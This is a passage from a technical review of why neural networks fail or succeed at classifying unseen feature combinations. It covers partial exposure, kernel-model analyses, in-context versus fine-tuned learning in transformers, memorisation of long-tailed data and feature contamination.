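The main text is probably right, because π1 values of 0.01 and 0.1 brought accuracy much closer to the zero-shot level in the equal-correlation control. The settings in the right-hand column have the same π1 and a weaker correlation, so they should do at least as well. For the faces, the researchers found no clear difference between the two methods. If the result for the points is real, models can extrapolate differently after training on two sets that both depart from partial exposure and have the same reduced ρ. Here too, however, only one of the two sets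 includes the test combination.

### The same data, different learners

The controls above keep the learner fixed and change the data, whereas *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) does the reverse. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, store information in their weights during training. They can also pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning.

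The researchers made artificial objects by joining two lists of 32 numbers, one for each feature. The label depended on only one of the lists. They used partial exposure in both ways of learning. One class had only one combination of features, so they showed it twice as often as each of the others to make the two classes equally common. This again made ρ 0.58 between these classes. They also included a third label, unrelated to the test, to rule out random guessing.

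When a transformer learned these examples in its weights, it classified the held-out combination entirely by the rule. When it had the examples only in its context, it chose the two relevant labels equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would. Before the context test, the researchers had trained the transformer on other in-context problems that either strategy could solve, so this training did not favour either one.

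The same correlation and the same empty group thus produced no failure in one case and chance performance in the other. Partial exposure doesn't always harm a neural network, even one that learns in its weights. ResNets and LSTMs gave different results, but these artificial features were already separated into two lists, while a ResNet has to extract its features from pixels.

Chan and colleagues then tested language models in context, with words for colours and shapes as the features and nonsense words as the labels. In cue conflict, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, tended to generalise by colour, whereas people usually generalise by shape. It followed the discriminant more often after partial exposure than in this cue-conflict baseline, whether the discriminant was colour or shape, which is evidence of partly rule-based generalisation. A 7-billion-parameter model was less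 rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model was almost purely exemplar-based.

When the transformers trained only on artificial data, making them larger did not make their in-context learning rule-based, but training them on prompts that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns and that only large models learn them. These models date from 2022 and are small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's systems would perform.

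### Larger grids of combinations

When each feature has more than two values, researchers can vary which combinations a network sees in training while always holding out the test combinations. Madan, Henry and colleagues did this for objects seen from different angles in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020). One of their datasets contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with six categories and six viewpoints. Another contains rendered street scenes with five car models in five ranges of viewpoint. Two more contain handwritten digits that vary in position or size.

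The networks had to identify both the category and the viewpoint, so each feature was the discriminant for one answer and the distractor for the other. The researchers set aside one combination from every row and column of the grid for testing. They then built training sets of equal size from increasing numbers of the remaining combinations, so sets with more combinations had fewer images of each.

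Accuracy on the unseen combinations improved substantially as the number of training combinations grew. Accuracy on new images of the training combinations fell somewhat, because the networks had more variety to learn from the same number of images. Madan and colleagues ruled out the possibility that additional viewpoints helped merely by being closer to the ones in the test.

Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network with two outputs. On the training combinations, the single network did equally well or slightly better. Doubling the single network's width did not close the gap on unseen combinations, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from having more units.

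Madan and colleagues attribute this to units that specialise. They scored each unit for selectivity, S, which is high if the unit responds mainly to one category, and invariance, I, which is high if that response hardly changes with viewpoint. The unit's specialisation is √(SI). For units that respond mainly to one viewpoint, the roles of category and viewpoint are reversed. Specialisation increased with the number of training combinations and was higher in the separate networks. Accuracy followed the same pattern, but the researchers did not manipulate specialisation directly, so the evidence that it improves extrapolation is correlational.

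*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) describes the same trade-off in models that answer questions about pictures. With fewer combinations in training, accuracy rose on familiar combinations and fell on new ones. After the least varied training, even a model that started with an ideal representation of the objects struggled to reach 80% on new combinations, while it was nearly perfect on familiar ones. Failure to extract the features from the pixels can't explain that gap.

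#### More combinations also weaken the association

These experiments keep the number of images fixed, but not the correlation. For features with several values, a common measure of association is Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the size of ρ when both features are binary. Suppose a share c of all possible combinations appears in training, all equally often, and every value of each feature is equally common. If m is the number of values of the feature that has fewer of them, then

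V = √((1/c − 1)/(m − 1)).

For the six categories and six viewpoints of the toy vehicles, this gives:

| Combinations per category | Share of the grid | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.20 |

As the training set includes more combinations of category and viewpoint, the correlation between them weakens. The improvement on unseen combinations could therefore come from the greater variety, the weaker correlation, or both.

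The same issue affects *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025). They trained ResNets to identify two features of an image, such as colour and shape. Each feature had n values, and each value appeared in k combinations in the training data. In one series, they increased n while leaving out one combination per value (k = n − 1) and keeping the dataset size fixed. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved, but V equals 1/(n − 1) in this design, so it also fell, for example from 0.5 at n = 3 to 0.25 at n = 5.

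Using up to four times as many images of the same combinations still left accuracy on unseen combinations 60 to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. This is one way to hold the association fixed, but the result was nearly inevitable because, with n = 3 and k = 1, each colour appeared with only one shape, as in cue conflict. More images of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity between colour and shape.

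Uselis and colleagues prove that a strong association does no harm in one case. Suppose a network represents each combination as the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape, and the vectors are sufficiently independent. Two training combinations per value are then enough for a linear classifier to get every unseen combination right. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100, which gives a V of 0.67. In practice, networks trained from scratch came close to such a representation only when they saw more than about three quarters of the combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations then exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. This figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

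#### Increasing variety at a fixed association

An experiment on image generation comes closer to separating variety from association. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, to draw simple objects with a requested colour and shape. They then requested combinations not seen in training, and a program checked the colour and shape in each picture.

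The experiments used four shapes, eight colours and a total of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. At each total, accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and colour rose with the share of combinations in the training set. When that share was fixed, adding images did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 75% of the combinations, the models drew every unseen combination correctly.

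So far the association varies along with the number of combinations, as before. But Sethi and colleagues also changed the size of the grid, using four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours, with about 15,000 images each time. What best predicted accuracy was the average number of colours in which the models had seen each shape:

| Colours per shape in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
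|---|---|
| 2 | Near 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

If a quarter of the combinations appear in training, a model sees each shape in two of eight colours, or in four of sixteen. When the combinations are balanced, V depends only on the share of combinations and the number of shapes, so doubling the number of colours doesn't change it. Accuracy still rises from near 40% to at least 59%, even though there are half as many images per combination.

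Unlike the equal-correlation control, this comparison adds no examples of the tested combinations, so it is better evidence that the strength of the association does not determine extrapolation. But the balance is only approximate, and a model that draws a requested shape may fail for different reasons than one that recognises it. Variety also didn't help with every pair of features. When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with the number of objects, the models drew the right shape in only 10.0% of cases, even after training on 75% of the combinations. Most of these pictures contained touching objects, which the checking program merged into one.

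## Why seeing a distractor in only one class can harm extrapolation

In partial exposure, a learner that can already tell cows from camels on sand is also shown cows on grass. The rule it used on sand would classify the new pictures correctly, yet the learner gets worse at recognising camels on grass. Dasgupta and colleagues measured this effect but did not establish its cause, and suggested that kernel models might help explain it. A kernel model bases every prediction on how similar the input is to the training examples, and the case with two animals and two backgrounds is small enough to solve by hand.

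### Kernel models

A *kernel* is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel model gives each training example xᵢ a weight aᵢ and predicts

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The sign of the score f(x) decides the class. In the simplest version, training chooses the weights so that each training example's score equals its label, −1 or +1. The weights usually differ from the labels because similar training examples also contribute to each other's scores.

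A neural network is a kernel model if only its last layer learns. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of features φ(x), and the kernel is the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′). Gradient descent on the squared error, with the last-layer weights starting at zero, finds the smallest such weights that fit the data. A network that trains all its layers approximates a kernel model if it is very wide or starts with large weights, because its features then hardly change. Researchers call this the kernel regime. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) contrasts it with feature learning, in which the features adapt to the training data. Narrow networks and those that start with small weights do more feature learning, so a kernel model may describe them badly.

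Lim and colleagues used the eigenvalues of a kernel to explain which features a network learns first. The kernel also determines the prediction for a combination that never occurred in training.

### Cows and camels in a kernel model

In a simple example, all pictures in a group (the same animal on the same ground) are identical and have similarity 1. Two pictures that share only the animal (the discriminant) have similarity s_d, two that share only the ground (the distractor) have similarity s_t, and two that share neither have similarity 0. Cows have label −1 and camels have label +1. Camels on grass are held out for the test, so a positive test score is correct.

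In cue conflict, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. These have nothing in common, so the weights equal the labels, and a camel on grass scores

s_d − s_t.

In zero shot, all the animals stand on sand, so a cow and a camel have similarity s_t. The weights must be ±1/(1 − s_t) to offset this. A camel on grass has something in common only with the camels on sand, and scores

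s_d/(1 − s_t).

Partial exposure has three training groups. Call their weights a for cows on grass, b for cows on sand and c for camels on sand. They must satisfy

- a + s_d·b = −1
- s_d·a + b + s_t·c = −1
- s_t·b + c = 1

A camel on grass scores s_t·a + s_d·c, which works out as

(s_d − s_t) + 2·s_d·s_t(1 + s_t − s_d)/(1 − s_d² − s_t²).

The first part is the cue-conflict score. The second part comes from the cows on sand and is positive when both similarities are positive. The cows on sand would not affect a purely exemplar-based learner, but they affect a fitted kernel model indirectly by changing the weights of the other two groups.

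| s_d | s_t | 1 − s_d − s_t | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 |

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) solved zero shot and partial exposure for the case where both similarities equal S. Their formulas, S/(1 − S) and 2S²/(1 − 2S²), give the same scores as the first and third rows.

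In the first row, cue conflict produces a tie. Adding cows on sand changes the weight of the cows on grass from −1 to −0.71, because each group of cows now helps classify the other. The weight of the camels on sand rises from 1 to 1.29 to offset the cows on sand. This breaks the tie in favor of "camel", but the score is less than half the zero-shot score because the cows on grass still lower it. The answer is correct but closer to the boundary, and because real pictures vary, more of them would be misclassified.

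In the second row, the distractor adds four times as much similarity as the discriminant, and the extra data turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The three scores are in the same order as the accuracies of the networks that classified film reviews.

In the last two rows, s_d and s_t add up to 1, and partial exposure does no harm even when the distractor counts nine times as much as the discriminant. Harm therefore requires both a strong distractor and a positive remainder, 1 − s_d − s_t. A positive remainder means that two pictures of cows on grass are more alike than the shared animal and ground can explain. When the remainder is 0.5, the answer flips once s_t is about 1.9 times s_d, but when it is 0.1, s_t has to be more than nine times s_d.

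None of these formulas depends on the number of pictures in each group. If the share of cows on grass rose from 1% to 99%, ρ would rise from 0.07 to 0.99, but a camel on grass would still get the same score. This holds only because the model fits every example exactly and the pictures within a group are identical. With a penalty on large weights, group sizes would also affect the score.

### Adding up values

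Lippl and Stachenfeld's general theory covers inputs with any number of features. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many features they share, and show that this remains true after the inputs pass through an infinitely wide network with random weights. They then prove that a kernel model's output for any input is a sum of values, one for each of the input's features and feature combinations that occurred in training. They call this *conjunction-wise additivity*.

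With two features, the score of a training picture is

f(animal, ground) = f₁(animal) + f₂(ground) + f₁₂(animal, ground).

The last term lets the model fit any training labels. For a new combination, this term is missing, so the score is just the value of the animal plus the value of the ground.

A model that scores each pair by adding one value per item therefore can't learn to judge whether the items in new pairs belong to the same class. If items A and D come from different classes, the model needs positive scores for two items like A and for two items like D, and negative scores for the two mixed pairs. But the two same-class scores have the same total as the two mixed scores, so they can't all have the right sign. The model can still rank items, because the difference between two ranks is a sum of one value per item.

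#### Memorization leak

Even when a sum of values would solve the task, a kernel model may learn the wrong values. It uses the smallest weights that fit the data, and these tend to be spread over every term that helps, including the term for the full combination. In zero shot with both similarities at 0.25, a camel on sand scores 1, with 0.33 from the camel and 0.67 from the combination of camel and sand. A camel on grass scores only 0.33. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this drop a *memorization leak*.

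They derived its size for an addition task. Each of two symbols stands for a hidden number, such as −4 to 4, and the model has to output their sum. The training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol comes from a chosen set of p symbols. If the hidden numbers average zero, both overall and within the chosen set, the model's output for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

m = pS/(1 + (p − 2)S).

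S is the *salience* of a single symbol. It measures how similar two inputs are to the model when they share only that symbol, on a scale where unrelated inputs score 0 and identical inputs score 1. If the model represents the two symbols entirely separately, S is 0.5 and m is 1. With S = 0.4 and only one symbol in the chosen set, m is 0.67, so the model answers 5.3 for 4 + 4. With four symbols, m rises to 0.89. In this formula, m does not depend on whether the new sums lie inside or outside the range of the training examples.

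S depends on the network. In very deep random networks with ReLU units, S approaches zero, and the model becomes a lookup table that fits its training data but can't generalize to new combinations.

#### Shortcut bias

In partial exposure with similarities of 0.25, the camel has a value of 0.32, almost the same as in zero shot. But grass now has a value of −0.18, because it occurred only with cows. A model that classified by the ground would get two of the three training groups right and could memorise the third. The minimum-norm solution partly uses this strategy, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a *shortcut bias*.

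They studied it further in a task with two contexts. The first feature determines the category in the first context, and the second feature determines it in the second. Each feature has six values, three for each category, so each context has 36 pairs of feature values. The hardest version leaves out of training all nine pairs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Of the 27 remaining pairs, 18 belong to category 1 in the first context, and 18 belong to category 2 in the second. A model that uses only the context therefore gets two thirds of the training data right and all the held-out cases wrong.

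Each kernel model scored either 100% or 0% on the held-out cases. In the hardest version, only models that represented pairs, such as the first context with a particular value of the first feature, strongly relative to single features succeeded. The others gave large weights to the context alone and memorised the remaining training examples. When the training set left out fewer pairs, a much wider range of models succeeded.

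### How deep networks compare with the theory

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 photographs. They combined several images into one input, so that the category of each image was one feature. All the networks trained every layer. In the context task, they did as the theory predicts:

| Pairs left out in each context | Training examples that context alone gets right | Correlation of context with label | Accuracy on held-out cases |
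|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 of 27 | 0.33 | Below chance |
| 4 | 18 of 32 | 0.13 | Above chance |
| 1 | 18 of 35 | 0.03 | Above chance |

Accuracy falls as the correlation gets stronger, but the strongest correlation also has the fewest examples that contradict the shortcut. This confounds the comparison, as it does in the digit curve of Nagarajan and colleagues.

In the addition task, the networks' answers for new pairs were roughly proportional to the true sums but too small. Larger training sets and greater distance between the two images both brought the convolutional networks' answers closer to the true sums. Greater distance made these networks represent the two images more separately. In vision transformers, distance had only a slight effect.

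The theory predicted the direction of effects correctly more often than their size. In the convolutional networks, S changed substantially during training, so they were not in the kernel regime, and the slope did not follow the formula. With four symbols in the chosen set, the slope was smaller when the new sums lay outside the training range, although under the formula this should make no difference. Fully connected networks trained on all pairs containing −4 or 4 generalised perfectly, although the formula gives a slope of 2S, which is below 1 unless the symbols are fully separate. Lippl and Stachenfeld also analysed 1,800 existing models that aim to represent the shape and position of simple figures separately. Higher S was not associated with smaller errors in these models, whose representations were far from the structure the theory assumes.

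Feature learning can overcome the limit on same-class judgements. Networks that started with small weights solved that task, while networks in the kernel regime failed. In the successful networks, each hidden unit had identical weights for items of the same class, so a unit that learned to match A with B and B with C also matched A with C. Kernel theory explains how partial exposure can cause harm, but a network that learns good features may avoid that harm.

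### Learning from weights and from context

Chan and colleagues found that small transformers generalised by similarity from examples in the prompt but by rule from examples stored in their weights. The finding about weights seems to conflict with the results on faces and film reviews, where networks did badly after partial exposure.

The worked example suggests two reasons why both can be true. The first is that the transformers received the two features as separate lists of numbers, which favours a representation in which the combination adds little similarity. The lists were also drawn in the same way, so neither feature had an advantage. A ResNet may mix the two features or find the distractor easier. The second reason is that the inputs differ in noise. When s_d = s_t, partial exposure weakens the correct answer without reversing it, so a network can still be right every time if its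 inputs vary little. Chan and colleagues drew each list from a tight cluster, while photographs of faces vary a great deal. Neither reason has been tested directly, and separate inputs can't be the whole explanation, because Dasgupta and colleagues found some exemplar bias in small networks that received the two coordinates of a point separately.

#### Later language models

Results on larger models don't support a general rule that weights store rules and prompts store cases. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same made-up facts either through fine-tuning or in its prompt. One dataset linked fictional celebrities to descriptions. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others the training set contained both orders. The test gave descriptions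 of celebrities from the first group and asked for their names. The model was almost always right when the dataset was in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong and chose names that had come after a description in training.

This is close to partial exposure, because the model had seen both kinds of name and both positions, but never the first kind of name in the second position. The model failed on the missing combination when it learned in its weights and succeeded when it learned in context, which is the reverse of what happened in the small transformers.

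Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for reversed comparisons between nonsense words, and a minimal one when the model had to infer a category's properties from a single fact about it. Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge. In a test that withheld certain combinations of made-up mathematical rules, context again did better, especially with few examples. Chan and colleagues made in-context learning rule-based by training on prompts that required a rule, so Gemini's extensive earlier training may explain much of the difference.

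The question matters for AI agents that store their experience as notes and look them up later. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that such agents may need far more examples than a model that updates its weights, if the rule for combining concepts is simple. Suppose a task combines k concepts in pairs, and the agent gets every stored pair right and any other pair right with probability at most q. To reach an accuracy of 1 − δ, it must store at least (1 − δ − q)/(1 − q) of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. With 100 concepts, q = 0.5 and a target of 90%, that is 3,960 of the 4,950 pairs. But this minimum falls to zero once q reaches the target accuracy, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in experiments, stored notes work better for some tasks and weight updates for others.

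The type of task also matters. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that language models predict how people learn logical concepts at least as well as Bayesian models built from explicit rules. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) examines how GPT-J turns made-up adjectives into nouns, and attributes the model's choices to analogy with known words. English is irregular here, so the test can help distinguish analogies from rules, which predict the same answers where a pattern is regular.

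### When similarity is the better policy

A learner that always applies the simplest rule will misclassify genuine exceptions. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that people often depart from rules when they use language, so a model that followed the rules strictly would not speak as people do. Rare cases can also add up to a large part of the data. Bird photographs, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings.

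Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, analysed such *long-tailed* data as a mixture of many subpopulations, and assumed that a learner may be unable to predict the label of a subpopulation until it has seen a member. If a training set contains a single example of some kind, the learner can't know whether that kind is so rare that it will never matter or common enough to turn up again. Ignoring all such examples is costly. Feldman's numerical case has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong, which costs about

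0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The best achievable error in this case is about 15%, so the loss is considerable.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) looked for this effect in real networks by training thousands of them on random subsets of standard image collections. Each training example's memorisation score was how much more often networks classified it correctly when they had trained on it than when they hadn't. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples scored at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by about 2.6. The paper also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the total, for which a memorised training image clearly raised accuracy. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had this effect, and it usually looked very similar to the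 test image.

These benefits apply in-distribution and depend on the quality of the labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorisation can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. It can also lower accuracy on minority groups, as in experiments by Bayat and colleagues, where the classifier could keep relying on the distractor because it had memorised the exceptions. However, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorising rare features can help a linear model classify combinations of them that never occurred in training.

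#### A rule with one exception

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) introduces a task that requires a model to learn a rule and memorize an exception to it. The model learns that item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on up to item 9, but also that item 6 beats item 4. It should remember this exception and still infer that item 3 beats item 7.

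A kernel model handles this by giving each item a rank and each training pair an extra term. The extra terms are needed because ranks alone can't represent the loop in which 4 beats 5, 5 beats 6 and 6 beats 4. If the model is penalized heavily for using these terms, it gives items 4 to 6 nearly equal ranks, and item 3 stays above item 7. If the penalty is light, the model can rely more on the extra terms and keep the ranks small. In the extreme case, items 1 to 4 have ranks of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and so do items 6 to 9. Every neighbouring pair outside the loop is still in the right order, but item 3 is now below item 7. Without the exception that 6 beats 4, a kernel model can make this mistake only if it represents nothing but whole pairs.

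Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four small language models, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, on this kind of data, presented as results between sports teams or poker hands. The models generally extended the ranking correctly among the items on one side of the loop. Across the loop, some did well and others were wrong more often than chance. Cheng and Lippl also trained only the last layer, with a penalty on changes to its weights. Increasing such a penalty usually discourages memorisation, but here it made extrapolation worse. The comparison of items 3 and 7 eventually became systematically wrong, while accuracy on items 1 and 3 fell but never below chance.

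## Failures when the distractor is uncorrelated with the label

In nearly all the failures so far, the distractor occurred more often with one class than with the other during training. But a network trained on data with ρ = 0 can also fail when the distractor later changes. Nagarajan and colleagues built two image tasks in which a ResNet failed even though the distractor was uncorrelated with the label.

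### Blue and green pets

One task was to tell cats from dogs in tinted photographs with an empty red channel. Bluish pictures had 95% of their brightness in the blue channel and the rest in the green, and greenish pictures had the reverse. The tint was independent of the animal. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were greenish, but all the test pictures were. Accuracy fell by roughly 20 percentage points or more.

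Nagarajan and colleagues argue that these pictures contain a less visible correlation. Adding the two channels gives back the original image, whatever the tint. Subtracting the green channel from the blue gives the original image multiplied by 0.9 if the picture is bluish and by −0.9 if it is greenish. A linear rule that recognises cats in ordinary pictures therefore also works on this difference when the picture is bluish, but gives the opposite answer when it is greenish.

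The label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the tint t is +1 for blue and −1 for green. The difference between the channels encodes the product ty. If cats and dogs are equally common and the tint is independent of the animal, the correlation between ty and y is the average of t. When 0.1% of the training pictures are greenish, this correlation is 0.998, even though t and y are uncorrelated. At test every picture is greenish, so ty always has the opposite sign from y.

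On this account, the failure is a case of geometric skew because the 20 or so greenish pictures are too small a minority group to stop the network from using the difference. The failure shrank when 10% of the training pictures were greenish, which is consistent with this explanation.

The researchers also tested the idea on handwritten digits. Accuracy dropped when they trained a network on digits that lay mostly in one colour channel and tested it on digits that lay entirely in the other. Networks were more robust if each training digit was split equally between the channels, which makes the difference zero, or if some digits lay mostly in one channel and some mostly in the other. However, both controls also make the training digits more like the test digits, so a network that simply handles unfamiliar colours badly would produce the same pattern.

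### A line on every picture

The other task used CIFAR-10 images with a line through the middle of the last colour channel. Every training image had the line, whatever its class, so the distractor did not vary, as in the zero-shot setting. When the line was brighter at test, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 27 percentage points.

They trace this failure to the last channel, which mixes the line with a copy of the picture and so breaks their constraint that the input list the two features separately. Suppose the input has two numbers, y and y + s, where y is the correct label (±1) and s is a distractor of ±0.5 that is independent of it. The max-margin classifier has weights of 0.8 and 0.4, because using both numbers takes smaller weights than using y alone. Its score is

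0.8y + 0.4(y + s) = 1.2y + 0.4s.

This classifies all the training data correctly. But if s rises to 4 at test time, an example with y = −1 scores 0.4 and is misclassified.

A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the picture from the last channel and left only the line, changing the line's brightness no longer affected accuracy. In the main experiment, the channel had also held a copy of the picture, which the network used even though it was faint. Training on both pictures with vertical lines and pictures with horizontal lines also made the network more robust.

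### How far "correlation" can stretch

Nagarajan and colleagues also treat the added line as a special case of their theory of spurious correlations. In the small example, y + s always has the same sign as the label in training, so they count this sum as a spurious feature with no minority group. But the sum predicts the label only because it contains the discriminant.

If any function of the input can count as a feature, then every failure involves a broken correlation. When a network classifies its training data correctly and its test data badly, its own output is a function of the input that matches the label in training and stops matching it at test. Calling this output a spurious feature makes it true by definition that failure requires a spurious correlation. The claim is then useless, because nobody could have identified the feature before the network failed.

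The case for a hidden feature is stronger for the tinted pictures, because the feature follows from how the researchers made them and the explanation predicts that more greenish training pictures will help. But a product like ty correlates with the label whenever one value of the distractor is more common than the other, as is true of most distractors in real photographs. Most pictures are in focus, the right way up and taken in daylight. By the same argument, almost any dataset would contain a correlation. It seems better to keep ρ for the correlation between the discriminant and the distractor that someone actually changed. By that definition, ρ was zero for the tint and the network still failed, so a spurious correlation is not necessary for failure.

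Some failures involve no distractor. In another example from Nagarajan and colleagues, a single number determines the class, and the true boundary is at −0.5. The training examples lie at ±2 and ±3, so the max-margin boundary is at 0. If the test examples lie at −0.4 and −0.6, the classifier labels them all negative and gets every positive one wrong.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* describes a similar failure in a network with five hidden layers, trained to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π. Outside this interval, the network does not continue the wave. The training data don't determine how the function continues, because other smooth functions fit them almost as well. For example, the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of sin(x) differs from it by less than 0.01 everywhere on the interval, but at x = 3π the polynomial is about 800 and sin(x) is 0.

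### Feature contamination

In the tinted pictures and the pictures with a line, the input mixed the distractor with the discriminant. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can fail even when the two lie along perpendicular directions in the input and the distractor is independent of the label. The failure depends on the network being nonlinear.

Suppose a picture has two features. The animal is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the light is +1 by day and −1 at night. All the training pictures show animals by day. A max-margin linear classifier must satisfy the same constraints here as on the four-point data, so it gives the light zero weight.

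Now take a network with two ReLU units, one that votes for "cow" and one that votes for "camel". The smallest weights that give every training picture a margin of 1 are

- cow unit: 0.5 × animal + 0.5 × light
- camel unit: −0.5 × animal + 0.5 × light.

By day, the cow unit outputs 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and the camel unit does the reverse. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if both units used only the animal. At night, both units output 0 for either animal, so the network cannot tell them apart.

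The light can also vary in training. If it is 1 or 2, equally often for both animals, weights of 2/3 on the animal and 1/3 on the light still give every picture a margin of at least 1. Their squares add up to about 1.1, still well below 2.

### How a unit gathers distractor weight

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads to weights of this kind. In their model, each input has many features:

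x = Σ y zⱼ mⱼ (over the discriminants) + Σ zⱼ mⱼ (over the distractors).

The mⱼ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the strengths zⱼ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Changing the label y reverses the discriminants but does not affect the distractors. At test time, the distractors' strengths lie between −1 and 0 instead.

A unit that votes for "cow" picks up the distractors as follows:

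1. The random starting weights make some of these units respond slightly more to cows than to camels.
2. A training picture changes a unit's weights only if it activates the unit and its loss is above zero. Cows then pull the weights towards their own features, and camels push the weights away from theirs.
3. On a discriminant, the two effects add up, because its sign is opposite for the two animals. The unit gains discriminant weight, until nearly all cows activate it and hardly any camels do.
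4. On a distractor, the two effects oppose each other, because cows raise its weight and camels lower it. They cancel only while both animals activate the unit equally often. Once camels stop activating it, almost nothing lowers the distractor's weight any more.

If P₊ and P₋ are the shares of cows and camels that activate the unit, the push on each discriminant is roughly proportional to (P₊ + P₋)/2 and the push on each distractor to (P₊ − P₋)/2. This gives:

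| Cows that activate the unit | Camels that activate the unit | Push on each discriminant | Push on each distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A fully selective unit gains weight on each distractor as fast as on each discriminant of the same average strength. In a linear network, by contrast, every unit responds to every picture, so the updates to the distractor weights cancel throughout training. Zhang and colleagues prove that these weights stay about as small as they were at random initialization.

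#### What the theorem assumes

The proof for ReLU networks assumes that

- the classes are equally common
- the total number of features, d₀, is large, with a number of discriminants proportional to d₀ and a number of distractors proportional to d₀/log d₀
- the input has at least on the order of d₀^2.01 dimensions
- the network has one hidden layer of m units, with m at least on the order of d₀ and at most on the order of the input dimension, and training does not change its output weights of ±1/m
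- training uses small steps, a large batch of fresh examples at each step, and the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin or zero, whichever is larger
- weight decay has a strength of at most the order of d₀/m^1.01.

After enough steps, the training loss is close to zero, but the loss on the reversed distractors is still of order 1, up to logarithmic factors. This does not directly imply wrong answers, because the hinge loss is positive whenever the margin is below 1, even if the answer is correct. There are also fewer distractors than discriminants, by a factor of about log d₀. The theorem is therefore compatible with a network that becomes less confident at test time but still classifies most examples correctly.

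The assumed weight decay is too weak to matter. At each step, the gradient adds on the order of ηd₀/m to a selective unit's total weight on the discriminants, where η is the step size. Decay removes at most on the order of ηd₀/m^1.01, which is smaller by a factor of m^0.01. That factor grows very slowly and is only about 1.15 for a million units, so the theorem is little guide to the decay strengths people use in practice. But stronger decay would not specifically suppress the distractors, because it shrinks all weights by the same proportion. In the example with two units, the network must use the light to keep its weights as small as possible.

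The distractors' positive average matters as much as the units' selectivity. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, the distractor averaged zero, and with ρ = 0 its weight would have had no head start. If the distractors in Zhang and colleagues' model averaged zero, the pushes in the table would largely vanish too. Subtracting the average from every input feature might reduce contamination in the first layer. It would help later layers less, because ReLU units never output negative numbers, so the features they pass on have positive averages.

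*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that training on data from a single domain discards the information specific to that domain. Despite the apparent contradiction, this claim and the theory can both be true if the distractor is constant in training. In the example with two units, the light never changes during training, so the outputs carry no information about it, but they still depend on it.

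#### Evidence from larger networks

Zhang and colleagues found contamination in simulations with 32 discriminants and 32 distractors. It also occurred with smoother activation functions, a different optimiser, and labels that depended nonlinearly on the discriminants.

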